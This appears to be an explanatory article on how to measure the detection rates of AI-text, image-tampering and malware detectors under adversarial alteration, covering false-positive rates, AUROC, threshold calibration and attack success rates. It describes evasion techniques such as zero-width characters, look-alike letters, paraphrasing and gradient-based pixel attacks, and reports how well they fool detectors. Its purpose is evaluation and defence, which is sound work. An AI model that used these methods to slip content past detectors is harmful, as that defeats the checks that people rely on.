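# Measuring how well machine-learning detectors catch deliberately altered content

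## What is a detection rate, and what is being detected?

Machine-learning detectors sort content when there is too much for people to check by hand. Universities and employers use them to find text that a language model wrote, and security firms use them to find malicious files. People who want to get past a detector alter what they submit. Spammers misspell the words that mail filters look for, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates early demonstrations against learned spam filters to 2004. The usual measure of how well a detector handles altered content is its detection rate, which is the share of the inputs it should flag that it does flag. The rate is easy to calculate, but deciding which inputs to count is harder, because two kinds of detector go by the same name and each should flag different inputs.

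### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

A learned detector gives every input a score, which is higher when there is more evidence that the input is of the kind it is meant to detect. Someone picks a threshold, and the detector flags whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the inputs that should be flagged (the positives), but also flags more that should not be. Changing the threshold cannot fix scores that rank inputs in the wrong order. Wan and Yang (2026) point out in *VoteAlign* that when a normal image scores higher than an attack, any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the image also misses the attack.

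With the threshold in place, each input ends in one of four ways. ANSSI's *Detection Performance Metrics*, a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, works through a batch of 10,000 items, 10 of them malicious:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 (true positives, TP) | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 10 |
| Benign | 10 (false positives, FP) | 9,980 (true negatives, TN) | 9,990 |

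Three ratios come out of this table.

- True-positive rate (TPR), the formal name for the detection rate: TP / (TP + FN) = 8/10 = 80%.
- False-positive rate (FPR), the share of innocent inputs that the detector flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 10/9,990 = 0.1%.
- Precision, the share of alarms that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 8/18 = 44%.

Plain accuracy is close to useless on a batch like this one. The detector makes 12 mistakes, while a program that flags nothing makes only 10, so it scores higher.

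ANSSI recommends the false discovery rate, which is the complement of precision, to people who run a detector, because it measures how much of the analysts' time goes on false alarms (here 10 alarms in 18). It also warns that "false alarm rate" can mean either this quantity or the FPR. But precision depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the detector. On 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign items, the same detector would raise about 4,000 correct alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of 99.9%. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports precision on a similarly balanced test set, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images and a threshold set on clean images for a target FPR of 2%. Precision measured on such a test set does not predict precision on a mail server where one message in a thousand is malicious.

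### Two tasks that share a name

A content detector classifies an input, for example by whether a machine wrote a text or whether a file is malicious. The attacker starts with something the detector should catch and disguises it. In the Android malware contest that *DeepTrust* (2025) describes, a detector must keep its FPR at or below 1% on benign apps. The organisers then measure its TPR on malware when the attacker is allowed to change 0, 25, 50 and 100 features. The altered samples still count as positives because they still represent malware.

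A tampering detector checks whether someone has altered an input, such as an image, to fool a classifier, the separate model that labels it. Every positive is by definition an altered input. Wan and Yang's detector guards CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels. Their attacker takes an image that CLIP labels correctly and alters it until CLIP labels it wrongly, changing no pixel by more than 3/255 of its range. These successful attacks are the positives, and normal images are the negatives.

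For text, untouched human writing would be a negative and disguised machine writing a positive for both a content detector and a tampering detector. Human writing that someone has altered would be a positive only for the tampering detector, and untouched machine writing only for the content detector. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, worked on both tasks with images. They first separated deepfakes from real photographs, then adversarially altered images from clean ones. An unaltered deepfake is a positive in the first experiment and a negative in the second.

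Altered human writing matters in practice because people often run their prose through grammar checkers and formatting tools. Yet most tests of AI-text detectors alter only the machine-written text. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) leave the FPR out of the table of attack results in *Luminol-AIDetect* because the attacks don't change the human text, so each detector's FPR is the same under every attack.

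In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) altered both human and machine-written documents. One of their attacks inserts zero-width characters, which readers can't see. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human documents. Binoculars, a detector that compares the outputs of two language models, flagged 74% of machine text before the insertion and 80% after. This would look like robustness if it had not also flagged 62% of the human documents altered the same way. On a second collection of texts, two simpler detectors flagged all 1,440 altered human documents. Each of these flags on human text is a false accusation for a content detector but would be correct for a tampering detector.

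### How people alter inputs

Attacks that work by the same mechanism form a family. *Modeling the Attack* (Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) sorts text attacks by whether they change characters, words or whole sentences.

A character edit might replace the Latin "a" in "bank" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, so the reader sees the same word but the detector receives a different character. Synonym substitution swaps words one at a time, so that "the committee rejected the plan" becomes "the panel refused the proposal". In Shill and Nandi's data, it replaced about a fifth of the words in a typical document. A paraphrase restructures the whole sentence ("the plan did not survive the committee's vote"), and the attacker usually uses another language model to write it.

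The detection rate depends heavily on the family of attack. At the same threshold, Binoculars detected 74% of untouched machine text, 68% after paraphrase, 30% after synonym substitution and 16% after substitution of look-alike letters. A detection rate "under attack" therefore needs the name of the attack beside it.

Images allow a more mechanical approach, because pixel values vary almost continuously. The attacker works out, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the classifier's error, and moves the pixel in that direction. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

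x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its true label, J is the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and after each one trims any pixel change that exceeds ε. AutoAttack combines three attacks that follow gradients with one that searches at random. The classifier labels the altered picture a truck, although a person still sees the car.

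These image methods do not carry over directly to other material. NIST notes that text is made of discrete units and has to keep its meaning, and that changes to malware or network traffic must follow the rules of the format. Applying an image attack to malware can produce a file that does not run.

Researchers call a successful alteration of this kind an adversarial example. It is commonly defined as an input x′ close to the original x that the classifier labels differently, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give two variants that use the true label c. One requires f(x′) ≠ c(x′), and the other requires f(x′) ≠ c(x). The three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are very small. They differ on images that the classifier had already mislabelled, where the last condition can hold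 without any attack. Wan and Yang avoid this problem by starting only from images that CLIP classifies correctly.

### What the attacker may know

Biggio, Fumera and Roli's *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014) gave an early systematic account of what an attacker might have: knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained model's parameters, and feedback from the model. NIST now uses a simpler scale from white-box to black-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or only final labels. Gray-box attacks fall in between. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker with no access to the model can still train a substitute, attack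 that, and hope the altered inputs also fool the real model.

When a tampering detector is tested against a "white-box" attack, the term is incomplete unless the report also states which model the attacker can see. Wan and Yang's attacker has complete access to CLIP and uses it only to make CLIP fail. The detector scores the finished images afterwards. An attacker who also had the detector's parameters could try to fool both at once. NIST's definition of white-box is broad enough to include attackers who know the defence, so two studies can both report "white-box" results after very different tests.

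### Reading one published figure

Kaul, Babar and colleagues built a tampering detector at Fujitsu Research. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), they report that the detector's true-positive rate against AutoAttack was 97.40 ± 1.07 per cent.

The detector represents each image in two ways. The first is the classifier's own internal representation, where images of the same class lie close together and an attacked image moves towards the wrong class. The second is made by scaling each pixel to a whole number and rounding it to a neighbouring prime, up or down according to a secret bit. At the two-digit setting, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, and then either 37 or 41. This rounding absorbs some small changes and scatters images of the same class, so an attack disturbs the two representations differently. The detector compares an image's neighbours in the two representations, partly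 by using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one set of points match those within another, even when the sets lie in different spaces. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses six such measures of mismatch to decide whether the image was attacked. In the default set-up, the images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the classifier under attack is ResNet-18, a widely used image network. AutoAttack is one of thirteen attacks in the table.

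A figure of the form "a ± b" usually gives the mean, or average, and standard deviation of results from repeated runs. The standard deviation (SD) describes how far individual results typically are from the mean. The standard error describes how far the mean is likely to be from the value that endless repetition would give. For independent results, it is the SD divided by the square root of the number of results. Elsewhere, Kaul and colleagues report a separate accuracy for each of five random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. These accuracies were 0.94, 0.92, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which give a mean of 0.942, an SD of about 0.015 and a standard error of about 0.007.

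The AutoAttack entry has no such list. Neither the table nor its caption states what the authors reran or how many times, and the caption doesn't specify whether 1.07 is an SD. The authors might have drawn new images, restarted the attack from another random point, changed the secret bits or retrained the detector, and a spread of 1.07 points would mean something different in each case.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is also missing, and a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. The FPR can be estimated from the 97.9% accuracy that the study separately reports for this detector against AutoAttack. If half the test images were clean, and both figures describe the same experiment, accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of clean images that the detector passes. That share is then 98.4%, and the FPR is about 1.6%. The same calculation gives FPRs of roughly 13% for the Mahalanobis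 detector and 21% for Feature Squeezing, two older methods in the same row. These are close to the study's stated settings of 15% and 20%, so the assumptions look reasonable. If they hold, the row compares detectors at very different operating points, where an operating point is a threshold together with the two rates it produces. Feature Squeezing's TPR of 86.50% came with about thirteen times as many false alarms as the first detector produced.

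A companion table gives the number of attacked images as 1,000. The entries for two other attacks are identical in both tables, so 1,000 is a fair guess here too. The strength of the attack is also uncertain, because the study lists two limits on pixel change for AutoAttack and the row label gives neither. Wan and Yang report more of these details with their main result. They caught 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks, with 27 false alarms among 100,000 normal images.

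A reader also can't tell from the entry that the attack was generated without taking the detector into account. Kaul and colleagues generated their standard attacks against only the classifier, and they report separately on attackers who also try to fool the detector.

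## At what false-alarm rate should detection be measured?

A true-positive rate (TPR) means little without the false-positive rate (FPR) that goes with it, because lowering the threshold raises both. Using the thresholds that come with published detectors doesn't solve this, because they give very different FPRs. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 AI-text detectors off the shelf on academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all written by people before ChatGPT existed. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of them. Fast-DetectGPT, which checks whether a text's words are more probable than the alternatives a language model would have offered, flagged 25.2%. Log-rank, an older test based on how highly a language model ranks each word among its guesses, flagged 100.0%. It would presumably flag every machine-written manuscript too, giving it a TPR of 100% even though it couldn't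 tell the two kinds apart.

A fair comparison therefore fixes the FPR first and then measures how much each detector catches. The right FPR depends on how many innocent inputs there are and what happens to the ones the detector flags.

### How many of the alarms are right?

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is a positive and that a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 positives, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 innocent inputs, which is 999. That makes 1,094 alarms, of which about 9% are right. With p for the share of inputs that are positive (the base rate), the general formula is

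precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Most people guess that precision is much nearer 95%, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Raising the TPR to 100% would increase precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the FPR to 0.1% would increase it to 49%.

Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, noted that even a network intrusion detector that catches every attack at a false-positive rate of 1% produces a huge number of false alarms in realistic traffic. They also doubted that people can judge very small rates by eye, for example whether 0.1% is much better than 0.5%. They recommended plotting the true-positive rate against the share of alarms that are false, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate.

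The attacker can also influence the base rate by choosing how often to attack. Cárdenas and Baras give the example of a poor detector with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 50%. An operator who ignores its alarms a fifth of the time and otherwise trusts them will misclassify 40% of events, whatever base rate the attacker picks. Any other mix of ignoring and trusting the alarms does worse at some base rate. Precision changes with the base rate, so a figure measured last year may not hold if the attacker now attacks more or less often.

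For AI-written essays, the base rate may be far higher than one in 1,000, in which case most alarms are correct. But an FPR of 1% still means 100 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays, however many dishonest essays are submitted with them. A security team can set its target FPR from the lowest precision its analysts will accept. At a base rate of one in 1,000 and a TPR of 95%, for example, an FPR of about 0.095% makes half the alarms correct. A university can instead set its target from the number of honest students it is prepared to investigate.

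### AUROC, partial AUROC and a fixed FPR

Many studies avoid choosing a single false-alarm rate by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

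There is a decent case for AUROC because it needs no threshold and so can compare detectors whose scores are on unrelated scales. It also uses every score in the test set, while TPR at 1% FPR depends on a threshold set by a handful of the highest-scoring innocent inputs. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) follows earlier work in using AUROC as the main measure for its text detector, with TPR at 5% FPR as a supplement.

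AUROC gives an FPR of 60% as much weight as an FPR of 0.6%, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low FPR. For example, one detector might score half the positives above every innocent input but be unable to tell the other half from innocent inputs. Another might score positives slightly higher on average, with the scores of both groups following bell curves of the same width. Both can have an AUROC of 0.75, but at 1% FPR the first catches 50.5% of positives and the second about 8.5%.

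Real detectors differ in the same way. Among the nine that Shill and Nandi tested on unaltered text, RADAR, a classifier trained in competition with a paraphrasing program, had the highest AUROC at 0.874, compared with 0.854 for Binoculars. But at 1% FPR, RADAR caught 24% of the machine-generated text, while Binoculars caught 74%.

The two measures can move in opposite directions under the same attack. When Shill and Nandi ran the machine text through DIPPER, a language model built for paraphrasing, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.74 to 0.68, both statistically significant changes. The paraphraser had made the scores of machine text more uniform. That would lift the lowest scores past those of many human documents, which raises the AUROC, and pull some of the highest below the threshold, which lowers the TPR. Someone reading only the AUROC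 would conclude that paraphrasing had helped the detector. Across the nine detectors, AUROC rose for five, but TPR at 1% FPR fell for all of them.

*ARB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-text detectors, puts TPR at 1% FPR first and AUROC second. It notes that a detector can keep a respectable AUROC while catching almost nothing at a low FPR. *Modeling the Attack* reports TPR at 1%, 3% and 5% FPR.

Partial AUROC is a compromise. It averages the TPR over only the low end of the curve, up to some limit α:

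partial AUROC = (1/α) × ∫₀^α TPR(t) dt

Here t is the FPR, and dividing by α makes the result an average TPR. Wan and Yang set α to 0.1%. The partial AUROC covers a range of thresholds, so it is less sensitive than a single TPR to the exact threshold. However, its scale is unfamiliar. Guessing scores α/2, which is 0.05% when α is 0.1% and 2.5% when α is 5%, so results with different values of α aren't comparable.

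*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) uses the whole curve but halves the weight with every five-percentage-point increase in FPR. Half the total weight still falls on FPRs above 5%, and only about 13% on those below 1%, so the result mostly describes thresholds that a university could not use.

The TPR at a fixed FPR comes closest to what someone running a detector will experience. However, the ranking of detectors at 1% FPR may not hold at 0.1%, and researchers who report only one rate can choose the one that favors their results. Reporting the TPR at 0.1%, 1% and 5% FPR largely prevents this, and a ROC curve with logarithmic axes makes the low end visible. AUROC is still useful alongside these measures because it shows whether a detector that fails at low FPR has any ranking ability to improve.

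### Setting the threshold

To measure a TPR at 1% FPR, the tester first has to find the threshold that gives a 1% FPR. This requires a calibration set, a collection of benign inputs used neither in training the detector nor in the final test.

A false-alarm rate has to be measured on unaltered content, and it is getting harder to be sure that a text was written by a human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but some of these may have been written with AI, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Older text is more certain to be human-written, but it is less like what people submit today.

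The usual method is to score the calibration inputs and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores, so that 1% of the inputs score above it. Shill and Nandi did this with 720 unaltered human documents for each collection of texts. For Binoculars on the first collection, the threshold was −0.869. They checked it on another 720 human documents, and it flagged 6 of them (0.8%). It also flagged 531 of 720 machine documents, which gives the TPR of 74%. Across all nine detectors, the realised FPR was 1.1% on the first collection and 0.9% on the second.

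Those are good results, but the method doesn't guarantee that any single threshold will meet the target FPR. The 99th percentile of a sample is only an estimate, and it is about as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets with a target FPR of 5% and found that only about half the resulting thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five portions of the data, did no better.

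Their remedy is to choose a slightly higher threshold, by a margin that they calculate exactly. The user picks the largest acceptable FPR, α, and a tolerance δ, which is the acceptable chance that the true FPR turns out higher than α. With the n calibration scores in increasing order, the threshold is the k-th score, where k is the smallest rank that satisfies

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j) ≤ δ

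C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The formula comes from comparing the chosen threshold with the ideal one, which exactly a share α of all innocent inputs would exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if it lies below the ideal one, which requires at least k of the n calibration scores to lie below the ideal threshold. Each score does so independently with probability 1 − α, and the sum is the probability that k or more do. The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how the detector works.

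With 720 calibration documents, a 1% target FPR and a 5% tolerance for exceeding that target, the rule leaves two scores above the threshold. The plain percentile leaves about seven, which gives a roughly 57% chance that the true FPR exceeds 1%.

The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. The most cautious choice available is the highest score of all, k = n, and then only one term of the sum remains, (1 − α)^n. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

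n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At a tolerance of 5%, this method needs at least 59 innocent inputs to support a claimed FPR of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. It is better to use more than the minimum, because at the minimum the threshold depends on a single input and is usually much too strict. With 299 calibration inputs, the true FPR averages about 0.33%, a third of what the user was willing to accept, and the TPR is lower as a result.

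### What more calibration data buys

Wan and Yang used this rule for VoteAlign, their detector of tampered images. VoteAlign uses the internal features that CLIP computes while it classifies an image. Three small, separately trained models each turn these features into a score. Two of them had extra training on the 1% of normal images that scored highest, because those images determine where a low-FPR threshold has to go. VoteAlign puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them, and the rule of Tong and colleagues sets the threshold on the average. VoteAlign flags an image above the threshold only if it also passes a second test, a support vector machine with a fixed boundary. The second test can only cancel alarms, so the limit on the FPR also holds for the whole detector.

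VoteAlign was calibrated on 50,000 normal images with a target FPR of 0.1% and a tolerance of 5%. It raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 test images, an FPR of 0.027%. Seven other detectors, calibrated by the same rule on the same images, had FPRs between 0.053% and 0.099%. All eight stayed under the target but had different FPRs, so "at 0.1% FPR" refers only to their shared target. VoteAlign had the highest TPR even though its lower FPR put it at a disadvantage. When the detector with the higher TPR also has the higher measured FPR, part of its lead may come from a looser threshold.

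Wan and Yang then kept the trained models fixed and varied the calibration images. With samples of 3,000, the realised FPR ranged from 0.007% to 0.036%, a fivefold difference caused by which normal images were in the sample. With samples of 20,000, it ranged from 0.024% to 0.031%. Three thousand images is only just above the formula's minimum of 2,995, so the highest-scoring image sets the threshold, and one odd photograph can move it a long way. With 20,000 images, the thirteenth-highest score sets the threshold, and it varies much less from sample to sample. The larger samples also raised the average FPR, from 0.021% to 0.026%, because a larger sample needs a smaller safety margin.

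The guarantee holds only if future innocent inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, however large that set is. Wan and Yang took thresholds set for a target FPR of 0.5% on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and applied them to satellite images from the EuroSAT collection. GeoLID, one of the older methods they compared, flagged 56.95% of the normal satellite images. Recalibrating it on 3,000 satellite images lowered its FPR to 0.2% but also lowered its TPR from 84% to 29%. VoteAlign flagged none of the 2,000 normal satellite images, whether its threshold was set on ImageNet or on satellite images.

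Text length can change a detector's false-alarm rate, just as a change of subject can with images. When Shill and Nandi cut their documents to 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of the human texts, so the accompanying rise in its TPR from 24% to 74% does not show better detection. A threshold set on full-length essays is therefore little guide to the false-alarm rate on exam answers or chat messages.

### Why refitting the threshold hides false alarms

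An attack can also make the inputs stop resembling the calibration set. Some studies choose a new threshold for each attack to correct for this, but that removes the effect they should be measuring.

Suppose human texts score around 0, machine texts score around 3, and the threshold is 2. Someone then alters every text in a way that adds 4 to its score. If the tester refits the threshold to 6, the TPR and FPR stay the same, so the detector appears unaffected in the results table. In use, the threshold would still be 2, and the detector would flag every altered human text. The user can't refit the threshold because they don't know which alteration each incoming document has been through.

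DetectRL, a widely used benchmark for AI-text detectors, has this flaw. As Shill and Nandi point out, it includes altered human text but sets a new threshold for every condition on the test data itself. It uses the threshold that maximises TPR minus FPR, a quantity called Youden's J. Ayoobi and colleagues argue that a deployed detector needs one threshold, fixed in advance. Yet to compute their own stability score, they refit the threshold by Youden's J in each scenario and then penalise the detector for how much the resulting FPR varies. This catches some instability, but in the example above the FPR at the refitted threshold never changes, so the detector would get a perfect stability score.

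AUROC doesn't reveal these false alarms either. It is calculated across all thresholds within one condition, so it doesn't change when the scores of both classes shift by the same amount. To measure the false alarms, a tester has to set the threshold once, on unaltered innocent inputs, and count how many altered innocent inputs score above it.

### Altering both classes

Shill and Nandi designed their study around that count. From RAID, a benchmark of human and machine text in eight subject areas, they drew 1,440 human and 720 machine documents and took eleven altered versions of each. They drew the same numbers from DetectRL, using six of its own alterations and a seventh that inserts zero-width characters by RAID's method. Their nine detectors were Binoculars, three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, a related method called Lastde, log-likelihood, log-rank, RADAR and a RoBERTa classifier. Pairing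 each detector with the eleven alterations on RAID and the seven on DetectRL gives 162 pairs.

For each alteration a they calculated AUROC in two ways. S stands for the detector's scores, H and M for the unaltered human and machine documents, and Hₐ and Mₐ for the altered ones:

one-sided: AUROC₁(a) = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided: AUROC₂(a) = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

The usual, one-sided figure is the probability that an altered machine-written text scores higher than an unaltered human-written one. The two-sided figure is the probability that an altered machine-written text scores higher than a human-written text altered in the same way.

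In 39 of the 162 pairs, the one-sided AUROC was higher under attack than on unaltered text, and 31 of these gains were statistically significant. Once the human text was altered too, no pair showed a significant gain, and 93 showed a significant loss. A few pairs from the study's tables show how differently the measures can behave:

| Detector and alteration | AUROC, unaltered | One-sided | Two-sided | Altered human texts flagged |
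|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, zero-width characters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Binoculars, zero-width characters | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Binoculars, paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL), paraphrase | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 15% |
| RADAR, translation there and back | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 37% |
| Binoculars, synonyms | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0% |

The log-likelihood detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Adding zero-width characters to machine text raises its scores and makes the detector appear almost perfect, but the same characters raise the scores of human text even more. This is probably because a text full of copies of one invisible character is very predictable, whoever wrote it. On DetectRL, this detector and log-rank flagged every altered human document.

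The fourth row shows why the last column is necessary. Fast-DetectGPT's two-sided AUROC was 0.74 on paraphrased text, not significantly different from 0.76 on unaltered text, so it ranked documents about as well as before. But at the fixed threshold it flagged 15% of the paraphrased human documents, about fifteen times the intended rate.

Doing better on unaltered text did not protect a detector from false alarms on altered text either. Fast-DetectGPT can run on different language models, and it did better on unaltered text from both benchmarks with the pair its developers recommend than with the smaller GPT-Neo. On RAID documents with zero-width characters, it wrongly flagged 99.9% of the human texts with the recommended pair and 2% with GPT-Neo.

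Swapping synonyms has the opposite effect. It makes human text look more human, so altering that text creates no extra false accusations, and Binoculars scores a higher AUROC on the two-sided test (0.80) than on the one-sided test (0.67). If only cheats swap synonyms, 0.67 is the relevant figure. The two-sided test therefore doesn't replace the one-sided test, because they apply to different populations, and a tester has to know which alterations innocent people make.

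### Who alters innocent text?

Professional editing can raise one detector's FPR and lower another's. Park and colleagues collected 135,389 manuscripts from an editing service, each in the author's original and in the version that a human editor had corrected. (One of the three researchers works for the firm.) On the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's FPR from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Another table in the study gives somewhat different sizes for these changes, but the directions agree.

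Language models now do much of this work, and they have a larger effect. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of human abstracts that an AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged between 38% and 49%. Whether these count as false positives depends on policy. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded 99 people writing more than 350 texts, most of them with help from a language model, and logged every edit and prompt. They show that the same text can count as human or AI-generated, depending for instance on what share of machine-written words a rule allows. A university that permits AI proofreading has to include proofread essays when it measures false alarms, whereas one that forbids it would count flags on those essays as detections.

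Invisible characters are less common in honest writing. Text copied from a web page or a PDF can carry a few, along with odd spaces, but the alteration in Shill and Nandi's test left no three-letter sequence of the original intact. The 98% and 100% rates come from that extreme version, and the study didn't test the effect of a few stray characters. The study's milder alterations are closer to everyday writing. With misspellings, British for American spellings, missing articles or extra spaces, no detector flagged more than about 2% of the human documents on RAID. Polishing the DetectRL documents with a language model raised the figure to between 5% and 14%. Both benchmarks are in English and date from 2024, so newer models may give different numbers. Cleaning the text first also removes some alterations, which matters when choosing which attacks to test.

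How much all this matters overall depends on how many innocent inputs are altered. If that share is q, then

overall FPR = (1 − q) × FPR on unaltered inputs + q × FPR on altered inputs

Binoculars flagged 14% of the polished human documents. If 30% of honest students polish their essays this way, and the school allows it, a threshold meant to give a 1% FPR gives 4.9% overall. If one honest essay in 1,000 is full of zero-width characters, the 62% FPR on those essays raises the overall FPR only from 1% to about 1.06%. The overall figure then hides the high error rate for those few students, so it makes sense to report the FPR on altered inputs separately as well.

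A one-sided test is enough when innocent people have no reason to make the alteration, or when the alteration is known to move innocent scores away from the threshold, as synonyms do for Binoculars. Pixel changes based on a classifier's gradients meet the first condition, since nobody makes them by accident. Tests of a tampering detector should still include innocent photographs that someone has cropped, compressed or resized. In malware detection, few honest developers copy the features that attackers add to evade a detector, but many scramble their code to protect it from competitors, and a test that leaves out their apps will understate the false-alarm rate.

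## Which perturbed inputs should count, and how strong should they be?

Once the threshold is fixed, the tester still has to choose which altered inputs to count in the denominator of the detection rate under attack. Some altered inputs fool nothing, some no longer do what the attacker needs, and some would have been missed by the detector anyway. Including or leaving out any of these groups can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

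### One detector, three rates

Suppose a company's mail gateway uses a classifier to block malicious attachments, and every laptop runs a second detector. An attacker alters 100 malicious files to get them past the gateway, and 60 succeed. The laptop detector catches 80 of the original files and 62 of all 100 altered files.

| Altered files counted | Number | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
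| All of them | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| Those that got past the gateway | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Those whose originals the laptop detector caught | 80 | 60 | 75% |

The company mostly needs the 50% figure, because the gateway stops the other 40 files before they reach a laptop. The 75% figure is the share of originally detected files that the detector still catches after alteration. It leaves out the 20 files that the detector missed from the start, so it can make a poor detector look good. A detector that caught only 10 of the originals, and 9 of those after alteration, would score 90%.

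Wan and Yang use the second denominator for VoteAlign. Their 40-step PGD test starts from 5,000 source images and yields 3,066 successful attacks. CLIP either mislabelled the other 1,934 images before the attack or still labelled them correctly after it. VoteAlign flagged all but one of the 3,066, or 99.97%. Its rate over all 5,000 images could be from 61.3% to 99.98%, depending on how many of the 1,934 it also flagged. Those images matter to an operator who wants to hear about every attempted attack, but not to one who only wants to prevent wrong labels.

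That test used the same 3,066 images for all eight detectors, so the choice of denominator doesn't favour any of them. It could favour one in a comparison between two studies that protect different classifiers, because a more robust classifier leaves fewer successful attacks, and those may be easier or harder to detect.

Malware studies often use the third denominator. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, altered two collections of Windows malware and tested the results on EMBER, a widely used open malware classifier. They report that, among files EMBER had caught before alteration, 92.20% evaded it afterward in one collection and 98.35% in the other. But EMBER had caught only 73.4% and 42.1% of the unaltered files. Counting every undetected file in the second collection as an evasion would therefore include the 58% that EMBER missed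 before any alteration. Košťál and Jureček also ran several attack tools on each file, kept the best result, and left out files for which every tool failed. Their rates therefore apply to an attacker who can choose among several tools, and only to files that can be altered.

### Converting between detection and attack success

Many studies report an attack success rate (ASR) instead of a TPR. If the attacker is trying to fool the detector itself, and both rates count only inputs that it caught before alteration, then TPR = 1 − ASR. The rate over all positives is

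TPR under attack = TPR before attack × (1 − ASR)

This formula assumes the attacker doesn't alter files the detector already misses. In the laptop example, it gives 80% × 75% = 60%. The actual figure was 62% because the attacker altered every file, and the changes led the detector to catch two files it had previously missed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same formula for image classifiers, with accuracy in place of TPR.

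For a tampering detector, the ASR usually refers to the classifier that the detector protects, so neither rate can be worked out from the other. Together they give the share of attacks that beat the whole system:

end-to-end ASR = ASR × (1 − TPR on successful attacks)

end-to-end accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − end-to-end ASR)

The second line counts an attacked image as handled correctly if the classifier still labels it correctly or the detector flags it. Suppose a strong attack fools the classifier on 90% of images and the detector catches 95% of those, so 4.5% of all images get through. If a weak attack fools the classifier on 10% and the detector catches only half of those, 5% get through. The system is about equally safe in both cases, although the TPRs are 95% and 50%.

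The conversion works only if both rates come from the same images, attack and threshold. The TPR must also cover only successful attacks, because the detector may catch failed ones more or less often. Wan and Yang's counts can be used for a version of this calculation. TTP, the strongest detector they compared with VoteAlign, missed 136 of the 3,066 attacks, so 2.7% of the 5,000 source images led to an attack that fooled CLIP and evaded the detector. The figure for VoteAlign is 0.02%.

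### Does the altered input still work?

An attacker gains nothing from malware that crashes, an essay that has lost its meaning or an image whose true label has changed.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, checked this for Android malware. They took 100 malicious apps that the detector had caught and altered them with AdvDroidZero, an attack from 2023. Allowed 40 queries per app, it got 84% of them past Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector. The researchers then ran 50 altered apps on a phone alongside the originals, for four minutes per pair, and recorded errors and calls to the operating system. Of the 50, 42 ran without errors, but only 28 (56%) also made the calls that the original had made. Allowing for broken apps cut the estimated success rate from 84% to 48%. (Multiplying the rounded figures gives 47%.)

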